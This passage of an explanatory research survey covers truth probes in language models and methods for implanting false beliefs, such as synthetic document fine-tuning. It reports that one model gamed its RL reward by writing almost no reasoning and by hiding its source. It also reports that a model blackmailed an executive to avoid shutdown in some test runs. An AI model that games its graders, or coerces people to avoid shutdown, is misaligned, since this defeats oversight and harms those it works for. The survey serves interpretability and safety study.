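Suppose the developer fine-tunes a model on articles that are accurate except for saying that cakes bake at 450°F. The accurate sentences would lead the model to treat each article as reliable, so it would predict the memorised 350°F more confidently and incur a larger loss when the article gives 450°F. Because every article repeats the same number, changing the memorised temperature would be an effective way to reduce that loss. If the articles also said that the moon landing was a hoax, the model could reduce some of the loss by treating them as unreliable, so training would do less to change what it had memorised. Implanted facts should therefore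 be learned more firmly when the surrounding text is accurate. A truth probe should also start to score them as true, because the circuit that compares claims with memory already exists and the implanted claims would now match.

The two lookups suggest how this could happen halfway. Suppose training changes the lookup from cakes to temperatures but not the lookup from temperatures to cakes. The 450°F claim would then pass the first comparison and fail the second, and the 350°F claim would do the opposite. Each would leave a remainder with a squared length of 2, midway between a true statement (0) and a false one (4), so a probe would score the two claims equally. Large models are far messier, but equal scores could come from a half-finished edit like this one rather than a broken probe.

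### Changing answers by moving activations

Marks and Tegmark tested whether a model uses its truth direction by moving activations along the directions of their probes. They showed LLaMA-2-13B a false Spanish translation, asked whether it was TRUE or FALSE, and added the direction at the positions where they had located the truth signal. They scaled the addition so that, by the probe's own measure, it turned the average false statement into the average true one. Their measure of success was the normalised indirect effect:

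NIE = (D_shifted − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

D is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). For example, if D is −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, a shift that raises D for the false statements to 0.42 has an NIE of 1.02/1.2, or 0.85.

That is the NIE for the mass-mean direction fitted on statements about cities and their negations. The logistic regression direction had an NIE of only 0.33, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. Because a direction fitted on cities changed the model's verdicts about Spanish vocabulary, the result was good evidence that the model used something fairly general.

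As a control, Marks and Tegmark also fitted a direction on nonfactual text that ended in likely or unlikely words. This direction had an NIE of 0.70, even though the text had nothing to do with truth. They suspect this is because truth and probability are strongly correlated (0.95) in the Spanish data. If so, part of the other directions' effect may also have come from making statements seem more probable.

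In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) combined reading and steering in one general method. To find a direction for honesty, they ran a model on the same true statements twice, instructing it once to be honest and once to be dishonest. They subtracted the paired activations and took the direction along which the differences varied most. They then used this direction both to score honesty and to steer the model.

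Zou and colleagues' best-known results are on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model scored 29.9% when they took its most probable answer, and up to 69.8% when they used a truthfulness direction to choose the answer. They attributed much of the gap to dishonesty, meaning that the model gave answers it internally represented as false. But the same model scored 59.2% when they asked it to rate how truthful each answer was. That closed most of the gap without any access to activations, which suggests that the 29.9% was largely due to how the test elicited answers.

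Steering with a fixed direction raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 35.9% to 42.4%, and steering with a contrast vector raised it to 54.0%. A contrast vector is the difference between the model's activations on the same input under the instructions "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer". The two instructions prescribe different answers, so a direction built from this contrast could represent following an instruction to be honest rather than what the model believes.

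### What later experiments changed

Zou and colleagues had noticed, for a different concept (how pleasant a situation is), that the direction from logistic regression classified best but barely changed the model's behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, made this comparison systematically on three newer models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They constructed a continuous range of directions, from the mean difference to a version corrected for variation within each class. To compare the directions fairly, they adjusted the strength of each so that all of them disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

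For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probing direction was, in all three models. This held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. This is likely because correcting the mean difference helps a probe cancel out irrelevant features, but steering a model along the corrected direction changes those features too.

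Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the features aligned with a truth probe's direction with those that influence the model's answers. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions wrongly and split its activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both measures flipped 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

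The shared features seem to have pushed the model towards answering "True", whether or not that was correct. In a sample of 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from True to False and only 4 from False to True, and the model's accuracy did not improve.

Some evidence suggests that truth directions play a less superficial role. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) moved the activation of a premise along a truth direction, and the score of a related conclusion moved too. The direction thus seems to carry some of the information that models use to draw inferences. However, the scores also shifted in response to context that should not have affected the truth of the statement.

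The 2023 finding that researchers can change a model's answers by moving its activations still holds. But contrary to an earlier assumption, a direction that accurately separates true statements from false ones is not necessarily the one the model uses. A truth probe's accuracy therefore does not show that it meets Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use, which requires a separate test.

### Types of truth

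Marks and Tegmark found that truth probes generalise well between simple subjects. In the two larger of the Llama models tested, probes fitted on comparisons such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their "smaller than" counterparts were over 95% accurate on statements about translating Spanish words. They also showed that these probes detect more than how likely a text is. The most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. Probes fitted to distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some sets of negated statements like this one.

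In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether this extends to statements that are true by definition, as a matter of fact, by logic, within a work of fiction, or by common ethical judgement. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe fitted on any one type worked well on the others. The model apparently represents the truth of a statement about fiction, such as Frodo carrying the One Ring to Mordor, in much the same way as that of a factual statement, such as water boiling at 100°C.

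The probes failed on two kinds of lying, with AUROCs of around 0.55. In the first, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the second, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and Ying and colleagues counted true statements as the lies because those statements broke the instruction. The second result is weaker evidence against the probes than it appears, because a probe that followed world truth perfectly would have an AUROC near 0 under this labelling. A probe that followed the prescribed answer would have one near 1, so a value near 0.5 suggests that the probes followed neither consistently.

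A probe fitted on all the data together did well on all of it, so a general direction exists, but ordinary facts alone are not enough to find it. However, steering a smaller Llama model along the general direction slightly reduced its preference for correct answers, while steering along most directions specific to one kind of data slightly increased it.

Ordinary chat training changes how well a probe transfers, even when nobody has deliberately altered the model. On the sycophantic answers of the 70-billion-parameter model, probes fitted on the other types of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 before chat training and 0.62 after it.

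### Harder statements

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) kept the subject the same and made the statements harder to check. Their factual tasks start with statements like "The city of Paris is in France", then move to negations, pairs of facts and finally counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names. Their arithmetic tasks have one, two or three operations. They fitted a probe at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and concentrated on Llama-3.1-8B.

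Probes for simple facts were nearly perfect from layer 4 of 32. But between layers 4 and 10, the same probes ranked negated statements almost entirely backwards, with an AUROC near 0. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers. Whether probes can handle the word "not" therefore depends partly on which layer they read, which helps explain why earlier researchers disagreed about it.

Probes generalized less well when the task required counting. A probe fitted on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe fitted directly on the longer lists reached 0.82. Even directly fitted probes began to perform worse at three cities. In arithmetic, probes fitted on problems with two operations had AUROCs below 0.65 on problems with three.

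Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer these questions. A low probe score might mean that the model never computed whether the statement was true, so there was nothing for the probe to detect. The harder statements are also longer, which could account for some of the drop.

The wording of the prompt mattered too. Adding "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the fitted direction almost perpendicular to the one fitted without it. Probes fitted on two-step arithmetic transferred to simple facts much better with the question. But because the direction can change this much with the prompt, a researcher cannot safely apply a probe fitted on bare statements to answers in a conversation without checking it there.

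Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, changed only the surface of statements, using typos, unusual word order, negation and translation into French or Spanish. They refitted the probes on each altered version, so a drop in performance could not be due only to using a probe fitted to the original wording. True and false statements still became harder to separate as the text grew less like the models' training data. This happened in all four model families tested, even on questions that the model answered correctly in their original form.

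### Statements that are neither true nor false

*Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) uses two kinds of statements that have no truth value for a model to store. Synthetic statements are about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". Fictional statements are about things that models have probably read about, such as Bikini Bottom being in the Pacific Ocean.

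For each of sixteen models, they first fitted a probe to separate true statements from all others. Then they moved the synthetic statements into the "true" group, refitted the probe on the same activations, and counted how many classifications changed. The share was 4.8% for cities, 12.2% for medical treatments and 40.6% for word definitions. Most of the changes for word definitions were true statements that the new probe no longer classified as true. Moving the fictional statements instead changed fewer than 10% of classifications in every domain, never much more than relabelling random noise did.

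Dies and colleagues call this a test of how stable a model's representation of truth is. But only the labels changed, not the models, so the flips show how much a probe's boundary depends on what the researcher labels true. The boundary depends little on that choice for cities, where relabelling the synthetic statements changed few verdicts, but heavily for word definitions.

The finding could matter for implanted facts. The synthetic statements were disruptive because they read like facts but match nothing the model has learned, and the same may be true of a newly invented claim at first. If so, the claim's score could depend on which other statements the researcher used to fit the probe. This is a guess, because Dies and colleagues did not test models after fine-tuning.

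### Relying on a probe before any alteration

On an unaltered model, a truth probe works well for the fairly narrow job of ranking short, plainly worded statements about familiar facts. It should come from a middle or later layer, and its training data should include negations and use the same prompt format as the statements it will score. Within those limits, a high score is reasonable evidence that a claim agrees with what the model has learned. The claims about baking cakes at 350°F and 450°F probably fall within those limits, because they are short and about a familiar subject.

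A probe's score is much less trustworthy if the statement needs several steps to check, contains unfamiliar names, or is an answer the model gave to please a user. In those cases, a low score could mean that the model represents the claim as false, that it has not worked out the answer, or that the probe does not apply.

Before altering a model, a developer can therefore use the probe to score each reference fact and its planned replacement, in several phrasings and with negations. If the probe cannot rank 350°F above 450°F before training, its score afterward will provide little evidence about whether training changed what the model represents as true.

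## Implanting a false belief and reading it with a standard probe

After checking that a probe ranks the 350°F claim above the 450°F claim, a developer can implant the false 450°F claim and probe the model again. Slocum and colleagues did this with 24 false facts and three ways of editing a model. They also tested how each edited model behaved, so we can compare a probe's result for an implanted fact with how the model uses that fact.

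### Four grades of falsehood

They sorted the facts by plausibility because some beliefs are harder to overturn than others. Two of the grades refer to the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends.

| Grade | Number of facts | Example of an implanted fact |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Trump dropped his April 2025 tariff plan within days, and the tariffs never took effect |
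| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters approved an amendment in August 2022 that removed abortion protections |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

The cake claim is in the egregious grade. The full version also includes instructions to use frozen butter and add a quarter cup of vanilla extract.

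Facts from after the cutoff are a special case because the model has no earlier knowledge of the event to overturn. The real events were often surprising, so even the unedited model tended to treat the false versions as plausible. A model that accepts one of these facts has therefore learned something new but has hardly revised an existing belief.

Slocum and colleagues wrote a "universe context" for each fact, a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact is true. The description covers consequences that a single sentence would leave open, such as whether a year on Earth is still the same length if gravity follows an inverse cube law.

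### Prompts, weight edits and synthetic documents

The simplest editing method is a system prompt, text that a developer places before the conversation. It leaves the model's weights unchanged. For each fact, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts meant to be as convincing as possible. Slocum and colleagues kept the one that worked best on a test in which the model is given the true and false accounts side by side and chooses the more likely one.

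AlphaEdit changes the weights directly. It treats a matrix W in one of the model's MLPs as a lookup table, in which the activation for a subject is a key k and the output that leads to an object is a value v. It first searches for the layer that holds the existing fact and records the activations for the subject, the old object and the new one. It then looks for a change Δ that satisfies two conditions:

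(W + Δ)k = v_new

ΔK₀ = 0

The columns of K₀ are keys for knowledge that the edit should leave alone. Slocum and colleagues estimated them from 20,000 samples of Wikipedia text. Suppose W is the single row (2, 0), the key to edit is (1, 1), and the key to preserve is (1, 0). Both keys currently give an output of 2, and the edit should raise the first key's output to 5. Adding (1.5, 1.5) to W would do that but also raise the preserved key's output to 3.5. Adding (0, 3) instead raises the first output to 5 and leaves the second at 2.

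AlphaEdit suits simple swaps, such as changing the capital of France from Paris to Rome. To implant a whole story, Slocum and colleagues had to split it into single-sentence claims and edit each one into the model. The activation at the end of a subject, which AlphaEdit uses as a key, also carries information about the words before it, so long claims gave noisy keys. Short claims, such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%", gave cleaner keys but lost their connection to the rest of the story. Rephrasing each claim in many ways did not help. AlphaEdit did poorly in these experiments partly because it was not designed for this task.

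The third method is SDF. Slocum and colleagues based their version on the pipeline in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025). A language model lists types of documents that might mention the fact, such as textbooks and news articles, then proposes specific documents of each type, writes them, and revises them. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, for roughly $80 per fact. Slocum and colleagues mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the mix, usually one fact at a time.

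They also put a short marker at the start of each synthetic document and did not train the model to predict it. The marker and the web pages both served to stop the model from bringing up the implanted fact in unrelated conversations.

With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, models trained on paraphrases of the universe context did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents. But the models trained on varied documents were much better at using the fact in indirectly related tasks, a difference that a developer who asked only direct questions would have missed.

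How reliable the documents looked mattered less. Belief was about as strong whether Slocum and colleagues attributed the claims to well-known institutions, to invented ones or to nobody, although the one-layer model of Ravfogel and colleagues suggested that a model should change its memory less when it can recognise a text as unreliable. Even a note at the top of each document, saying that it was synthetic text inserted to make models believe something false, weakened belief only in the egregious facts. Ordering the model in training chats to pretend did prevent the belief.

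A false fact's plausibility was a better guide to whether SDF would work. Slocum and colleagues gave the unedited model multiple-choice questions with one true and one false option, and measured the probability it gave the false one. On most of their tests, this probability explained nearly 60% of the variation between facts in how well SDF worked (r² ≈ 0.6). The model's own ratings of each fact's plausibility were a weaker predictor.

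### Belief depth in behaviour

Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. It has three parts: whether the model uses the fact in related tasks (generality), whether it sticks to the fact under scrutiny and challenge (robustness), and whether its activations represent the fact as they represent genuine knowledge.

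For the first two parts, Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the implanted fact or the reference fact. Slocum and colleagues discarded ambiguous answers, so their rates cover only answers that clearly fitted one of the two.

They tested how broadly the model applied the implanted facts by giving it practical tasks, questions about consequences, and Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations built from a chain of guesses. One implanted fact was that traders unconsciously favour prices at Fibonacci ratios, a theory the documents credited to an invented Dr. Elena Marconi. When a user asked for help with a trading algorithm, the SDF model built the theory into its design and cited Marconi's research. When another user asked how much tuition revenue certain graduate programmes earn, the model listed the theory among the reasons for student demand.

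The prompted model also used the theory in both cases, while the AlphaEdit model left it out. Prompting and SDF generally led models to apply the implanted facts, although less reliably in practical tasks when the facts were egregious, and AlphaEdit mostly failed to do so.

The two successful methods differed in how well the false beliefs they produced withstood challenge. In one test, the system prompt told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The SDF model still answered that the 2022 Kansas amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model correctly answered that voters had rejected it. Across the other facts too, the instruction reduced belief only slightly in the SDF models but substantially in the prompted models.

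Slocum and colleagues also had Claude argue against each fact over four turns. The SDF model defended its Kansas result by citing high turnout in conservative rural counties, a detail from its universe context. The prompted model eventually conceded that its story was "problematic", but it never clearly returned to the true result. SDF beliefs generally survived these debates, except for some egregious ones.

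For the egregious facts, the model could appear to believe the claim when asked one question but not when asked another. The model trained on inverse cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to find the mistakes in a text.

Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, which writes out its reasoning, and let it generate up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. It switched between the implanted claim and the true one while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one example, it wrote that 350°F was common advice but still ended with 450°F.

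An SDF model might also be role-playing. To test this, Slocum and colleagues told an unedited model to pretend that the implanted facts were true, then gave both models situations in which a wrong answer would cause real harm. For the subtle facts and the facts from before the cutoff, the pretending model dropped the false claim much more often than the SDF model did. This is some of their best evidence that SDF goes beyond role-play, because the pretending model had done well on many of the easier tests.

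Beliefs implanted by SDF were much less robust to documents than to arguments. When a simulated web search returned the true account, the models' belief in the implanted facts fell substantially. However, when the search returned the false account, the unedited model also accepted it, despite having started with the true one. The result may therefore reflect how readily these models accept retrieved text, rather than a weakness specific to implanted beliefs. In either case, a model that can browse the web might not keep an implanted belief for long.

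### How the probe scored the implanted facts

Slocum and colleagues trained their standard probe on 200 general-knowledge items from DBpedia14, a dataset that sorts real-world entities into 14 categories. Each item describes an entity, such as a Colombian airline, offers two categories, and ends with one of them as the answer. The item is true if that answer is right. They recorded the edited model's activation at the final token of each item, at layer 35, and fitted a logistic regression to these activations. They then checked that the probe also worked on the simple true and false statements from Marks and Tegmark.

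They refitted the probe on each edited model, so a change in the probe's classifications can't be due simply to the edit shifting the activations. None of the 200 items were about the implanted facts.

Each implanted fact was scored on 40 questions. Each question had two possible answers, one matching the implanted fact and one matching the reference fact. The probe was run on each question twice, once with each answer. A question counted as a success only if the probe classified the implanted answer as true and the reference answer as false.

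Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the probe gives 450°F a score of 0.8 and 350°F a score of 0.3. This counts as a success. Scores of 0.8 and 0.6 would not, because both are above the threshold, even though 450°F still ranks higher. Under this rule, a probe that labeled every answer true would have a success rate of zero, and one that labeled each answer at random would have a rate of 25%. The margin that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues use would treat the second pair of scores as a smaller shift in the same direction.

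Both SDF and prompting had high success rates on most of the facts, but not on the most egregious ones. Typically, the probe classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false.

The success rates for prompting and SDF were more moderate when Slocum and colleagues applied the same probe to ordinary chat exchanges instead of multiple-choice questions. The rate was also high for the unedited model, which suggests that the probe worked less well on chat. This agrees with Poulis and colleagues' finding that a truth direction can change with the wording of the prompt.

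### Why a swapped score is weak evidence of belief

The standard probe gave similar results for the prompted and SDF models, but only the SDF models kept their beliefs when challenged. The probe results don't support the claim, in the introduction to Slocum and colleagues' paper, that prompted facts have internal representations distinct from those of genuine knowledge. In their summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, they write that prompting and SDF both fool standard truth probes. The difference appears only with adversarial probes, which are trained on implanted facts labelled by whether they are true in the real world.

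The prompted model's weights had not changed, and it could still give the true answer when told to think for itself. Yet the probe scored the reference fact as false, which fits the prescribed answer better than it fits the truth or the model's lasting belief. The probe's training items had the same weakness as Jayabahu's ally trials, because the replies labelled true were also the ones the context called for.

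Another interpretation is that the prompt gives the model a temporary belief and the probe reads it correctly. Slocum and colleagues wrote their prompts to persuade the model rather than give it orders, and the prompted models used the false facts in their work. When the researchers repeated the probe measurement with the system prompt that tells the model to doubt its training, the share of swapped scores fell more for prompted models than for SDF models, similar to the pattern in the models' answers. The probe may therefore track what the model treats as true at that moment, but not how easily a challenge could change it.

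Some made-up numbers show how little an overseer would learn from the swap alone. Suppose that half of a batch of implanted facts are deep beliefs and half are shallow, and that the probe's scores swap for 90% of the deep ones and 80% of the shallow ones. After seeing a swap, the chance that the belief is deep is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53

which is barely above the 50% it started from. If the overseer instead took the reading under a prompt that encourages doubt, and the scores then swapped for 80% of deep beliefs and 30% of shallow ones, the chance would be 0.8/1.1, or about 73%. Repeating the probe under challenge is therefore a cheap improvement, though it still cannot rule out that the model has learned to make the claim very persistently.

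A swapped score is even harder to interpret after SDF than after prompting, because it could also reflect what the model was trained to assert. The best evidence that SDF models believe their implanted facts is their behavior in unfamiliar tasks and when challenged. The probe results are consistent with that conclusion but add little support for it.

A failure to swap may be more informative. The probe's success rate was lower for egregious facts, which SDF models also abandoned most often under scrutiny. But this compares groups of facts, and does not show that the probe can pick out the fragile beliefs within a group.

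Wang and colleagues found a similar boundary in earlier work, published on the same blog in April 2025. They also examined both behaviour and internal representations, and concluded that SDF inserts all but the most implausible beliefs. They treated a system as believing a claim if it consistently behaves in accordance with it. Whether a prompted model meets that standard depends on which behaviours the tester includes, since the model applies the claim in its work but often gives it up in an argument. The probe results from the two studies agree on where SDF struggles, but the prompted models show that a probe can agree with some behavioural tests without settling how deeply a model holds a belief.

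### One model for any false fact

SDF requires a new round of fine-tuning for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger tried to avoid this by training one model to believe any fact a developer puts inside a special tag in its system prompt. This would let a safety tester change the model's beliefs by editing a line of text.

They mainly trained Qwen3-8B, using up to about 500 synthetic documents for each of 1,025 facts. Each document followed a system prompt with the relevant fact in the tag, and they trained the model to predict only the document. They included some true facts so that the model would not learn to treat whatever was in the tag as false. They also included ordinary questions with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact in the tag, and trained the model to answer these as it had before. They tested the trained model by putting a fact in the tag that had not appeared in training.

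They measured success with the belief rate, the share of responses that act on the tagged fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source, even in the written reasoning. On simple questions about unfamiliar facts, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts, and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

The results were less encouraging for a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, it acted on the tagged fact in about 90% of responses, but it usually cited the prompt when it did so. Its rate of acting on the fact without citing the prompt never exceeded 20%. Slocum and colleagues found that ordinary SDF worked at least as well on larger models, so this problem may be specific to putting the fact in the prompt.

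### Counting words of doubt in the activations

Sutradhar and Roger could not tell from behaviour alone whether their model believed the tagged facts, so they also read its activations. They used a Jacobian lens rather than a truth probe. The lens translates an intermediate activation into the words that activation makes the model more likely to produce.

A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Here it records how much each number in the model's final activation would change if someone slightly changed each number at an earlier layer ℓ. The lens uses one fixed matrix J(ℓ) for each layer, an approximation fitted on a small collection of texts. Multiplying an activation h(ℓ) by this matrix estimates its effect on the final activation, and the model's own output step then converts the result into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

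scores = U · norm(J(ℓ) h(ℓ))

Here, norm is the model's final rescaling step and U is the matrix that turns activations into token scores. Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens were on a list of words related to falsity, such as "wrong", "mistaken" and "untrue", and averaged the counts across positions. The list had 15 English words and 35 Chinese ones, because Qwen's activations tend to produce tokens in both languages.

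This method has the advantage of needing no statements labeled true or false. The lens was fitted on only 24 general texts, so it can't have learned to confuse truth with some other property that happened to match the labels. But the method assumes a model that takes a claim to be false will be close to producing words of this kind.

The results are clearest at the end of the tag, when the model has just read the whole fact and has not yet written any of its answer. The table shows how many of the top ten words are falsity words, averaged over layers 16 to 28 of the model's 36.

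| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True fact | 0.007 |
| Original | False fact | 0.534 |
| SDF on one fact | The false fact it was trained on | 0.006 |
| SDF on one fact | False facts implanted in other models | 0.324 |
| Trained on tags | True fact | 0.010 |
| Trained on tags | False fact | 0.013 |

The original model flagged false facts far more than true ones. An SDF model no longer flagged its own implanted fact. It still flagged other falsehoods, but somewhat less than the original did, so its training had not completely removed these words from its activations. The model trained on tags treated a false fact in the tag almost exactly like a true one.

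Fine-tuning might have changed the model's activations so much that a lens fitted on the original model could no longer read them. Sutradhar and Roger tested this by fitting a new lens to each trained model, which is similar to refitting a probe. The gap between false and true facts in the tag was still at most 0.004, so an outdated lens is unlikely to be the reason it is small.

A second check was less reassuring. They took false statements from Marks and Tegmark and put them in the system prompt without the tag. The original model's count was 1.74, but the trained models' counts were only 0.31 to 0.34, about 80% lower. Inside the tag, they were between 0.00 and 0.01. So the training also made the models less likely to flag false statements that nobody had tagged. They might have become more credulous about system prompts, or they might have become less inclined to produce words of doubt,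 whatever they took to be true. The lens cannot distinguish these possibilities. (Ordinary SDF also damaged the models' sense of which invented things are real, and did so more than the tag method.)

The lens also gave mixed results when compared with behaviour. In a further test on 80 false facts, a user told the model twice that it was wrong. A conversation counted as a success only if the model asserted the fact at the start and again after both rebuttals. The original model did this in 0.6% of conversations and the model trained on tags did it in 47%. The lens matched differences between models well, as fewer falsity words went with a firmer belief.

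However, the lens did not predict which individual facts the model trained on tags would hold on to. The rank correlation between a fact's falsity count and how often the model held on to it was 0.03, and the lens separated the facts the model never held on to from the others with an AUROC of 0.47, about the same as guessing. The counts were so low that they may have varied too little to measure a relationship. Still, the lens showed almost no sign of doubt in a model that failed this test in about half of its conversations. As with the standard probe and the prompted models, an internal reading taken before a challenge predicted poorly whether the model would keep the belief.

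### Training against a measure of belief

The model trained on tags sometimes cited "the provided facts" as its source, which a model would not do with its own knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger added a stage of reinforcement learning to stop this. The reward was 1 if the model acted on the false fact without ever naming the tag or the prompt as its source, and 0 otherwise. Another language model graded each response, including the written reasoning.

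The extra training raised the belief rate, which matched that of ordinary SDF on some tests. But the reward was almost the same as the belief rate, and Sutradhar and Roger warn that this makes the measure harder to trust. The model might have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the fact more strongly. They tested the model on different kinds of questions from those used in training, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

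Their failed attempts show how easily this can go wrong. An early reward gave some credit for indirect references to the prompt. The share of responses that followed the false fact reached 95%, but between 78% and 93% of those responses cited the prompt. In another run, the model learned to write almost no reasoning, so the grader had nothing to penalize, and the belief rate reached 1.0. Under an earlier version of the rules, Sutradhar and Roger found that 17% of rewarded responses did not reflect genuine belief.

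The reward did not use the Jacobian lens, so the lens is a more independent check on the final model than the belief rate is. After the reinforcement learning, the lens also became somewhat informative about individual facts. The model more easily gave up facts for which the lens showed more falsity words (the rank correlation with holding firm was −0.37, and the AUROC was 0.79). The model held its facts in 55% of the conversations with rebuttals, up from 47% before. This suggests that the extra training did more than hide the source of the facts, although the improvement under challenge was modest.

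None of this shows that the method works for its original purpose, making a model believe that it is not being tested. Sutradhar and Roger tried a scenario in which a model that manages a company's email learns that an executive will shut it down and is having an affair. The 27-billion-parameter version of their final model used the affair for blackmail in 13 of 120 runs without any added fact, and in 8 of 120 with a fact in the tag stating that the mailbox was a real company account, which is not a clear change. The model had rarely suspected a test even without the fact, so there was little suspicion for the fact to remove. Sutradhar and Roger do not claim that the model believed such statements about its own situation, because it might only have been going along with the prompt.

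## Models trained to state what they do not believe

Slocum and colleagues, and Sutradhar and Roger, wanted their models to believe false claims, so they counted a model that merely recited a claim as a failure. But such a model is useful for finding out what a truth probe tracks, because what it was trained to say differs from what it believes.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models of roughly this kind in two experiments, the first using wrong answers across a whole subject and the second using one false fact at a time. They mainly studied a side effect of such training, but their measurements also show how a truth probe behaves when a model's statements and beliefs may differ.

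### Five levels of wrong answers

The first experiment covered school arithmetic, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used a system prompt to instruct a model to answer each question incorrectly. The model then rewrote its answer three times, making it more wrong each time. GPT-4.1-mini rated every version for wrongness from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted the versions into five levels.

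For a trivia question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, a level 1 answer is Madrid, a level 3 answer is London, and a level 5 answer is that the tower is floating in the Gulf of Mexico. Madrid and London seem equally wrong, so the lower levels are only roughly ordered, but level 5 is clearly different. For an arithmetic problem whose answer is 108, a level 1 solution sets up the calculation correctly but then makes a small error and gets 110. A level 5 solution starts from a misreading of two of the quantities, then multiplies by one half instead of the percentage just stated, and gets 240.

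They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3.6-27B separately on each level of each subject, and trained control models on correct answers. They removed the system prompt from the training data, which left ordinary questions followed by confident wrong answers, with nothing to explain why the answers were wrong.

They then tested each model on new questions from the same subject. The model had never trained on the answers to these questions, so any change had to come from a general behavior it had learned.

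### Three readouts that disagree

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues compared three ways of measuring what the trained models held to be true. They let the models answer freely and had the answers rated for how wrong they were. They also gave the models multiple-choice questions with the true answer and one answer from each level, and recorded the probability of each option, averaged over different orderings of the options. Finally, they applied a linear truth probe and calculated its AUROC for separating true answers from wrong ones.

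Before training, the multiple-choice probabilities and the probe agreed. The more wrong an answer was, the more clearly both separated it from the true one.

After training, the three readouts came apart:

| Readout | Result after training |
|---|---|
| Free answers | About as wrong as the training data |
| Multiple-choice probabilities | Still prefer the true answer |
| Truth probe | Separates true answers from answers at the trained level less well, especially at the more wrong levels |

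So the most absurd answers, which the probe had found easiest to reject, became the hardest for it to tell from true ones.

The probe's score probably reflected, in part, what the models had been trained to assert. If it measured belief, the models trained on the most absurd answers would have come closest to believing what they said. That is hard to accept, because Slocum and colleagues found that the least plausible facts were the hardest to implant, and the multiple-choice probabilities show that the models could still pick out the truth.

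The multiple-choice result isn't a clean measure of belief either. The models were trained on free-form answers, so the training to answer wrongly might not have carried over to choosing a letter. If belief means treating a claim as true across questions and tasks, these models had no settled belief, since they treated the true answer as true in only one of the two formats. But the result shows that they kept the information. A model computes its multiple-choice probabilities from its activations, so something in those activations still distinguished the true answer, and the truth probe at least partly failed to detect it.

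A probe usually recovers more information than a model's outputs do. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small Qwen model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. It answered YES every time, although half the conclusions did not follow. Yet the gap between its scores for YES and NO ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.89, and a probe reached 0.96. The model could mostly tell valid conclusions from invalid ones but was strongly biased towards YES, and correcting the bias with a single number raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%.

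In that case, information was lost at each step from the activations to the answer. In the graded-wrongness experiment, by contrast, the multiple-choice probabilities still favoured the truth when the probe had trouble detecting it. The likely reason for the difference is that Villuri and colleagues fitted their probe on the same logical task, whereas Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used a general truth probe like the one in Slocum and colleagues' study. A general probe may score near chance because it uses the wrong direction, even if another probe could recover the truth from the same activations.

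Training can also change a model's answers without changing the probe's accuracy. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six models before and after chat training, on tasks that included judging whether negated statements were true. Probes had perfect or near-perfect accuracy on all six models. Before chat training, several models failed to use this information in their answers, and the training largely fixed that. Together, these results mean an overseer cannot assume a change in one readout will appear in the others.

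### Emergent misalignment

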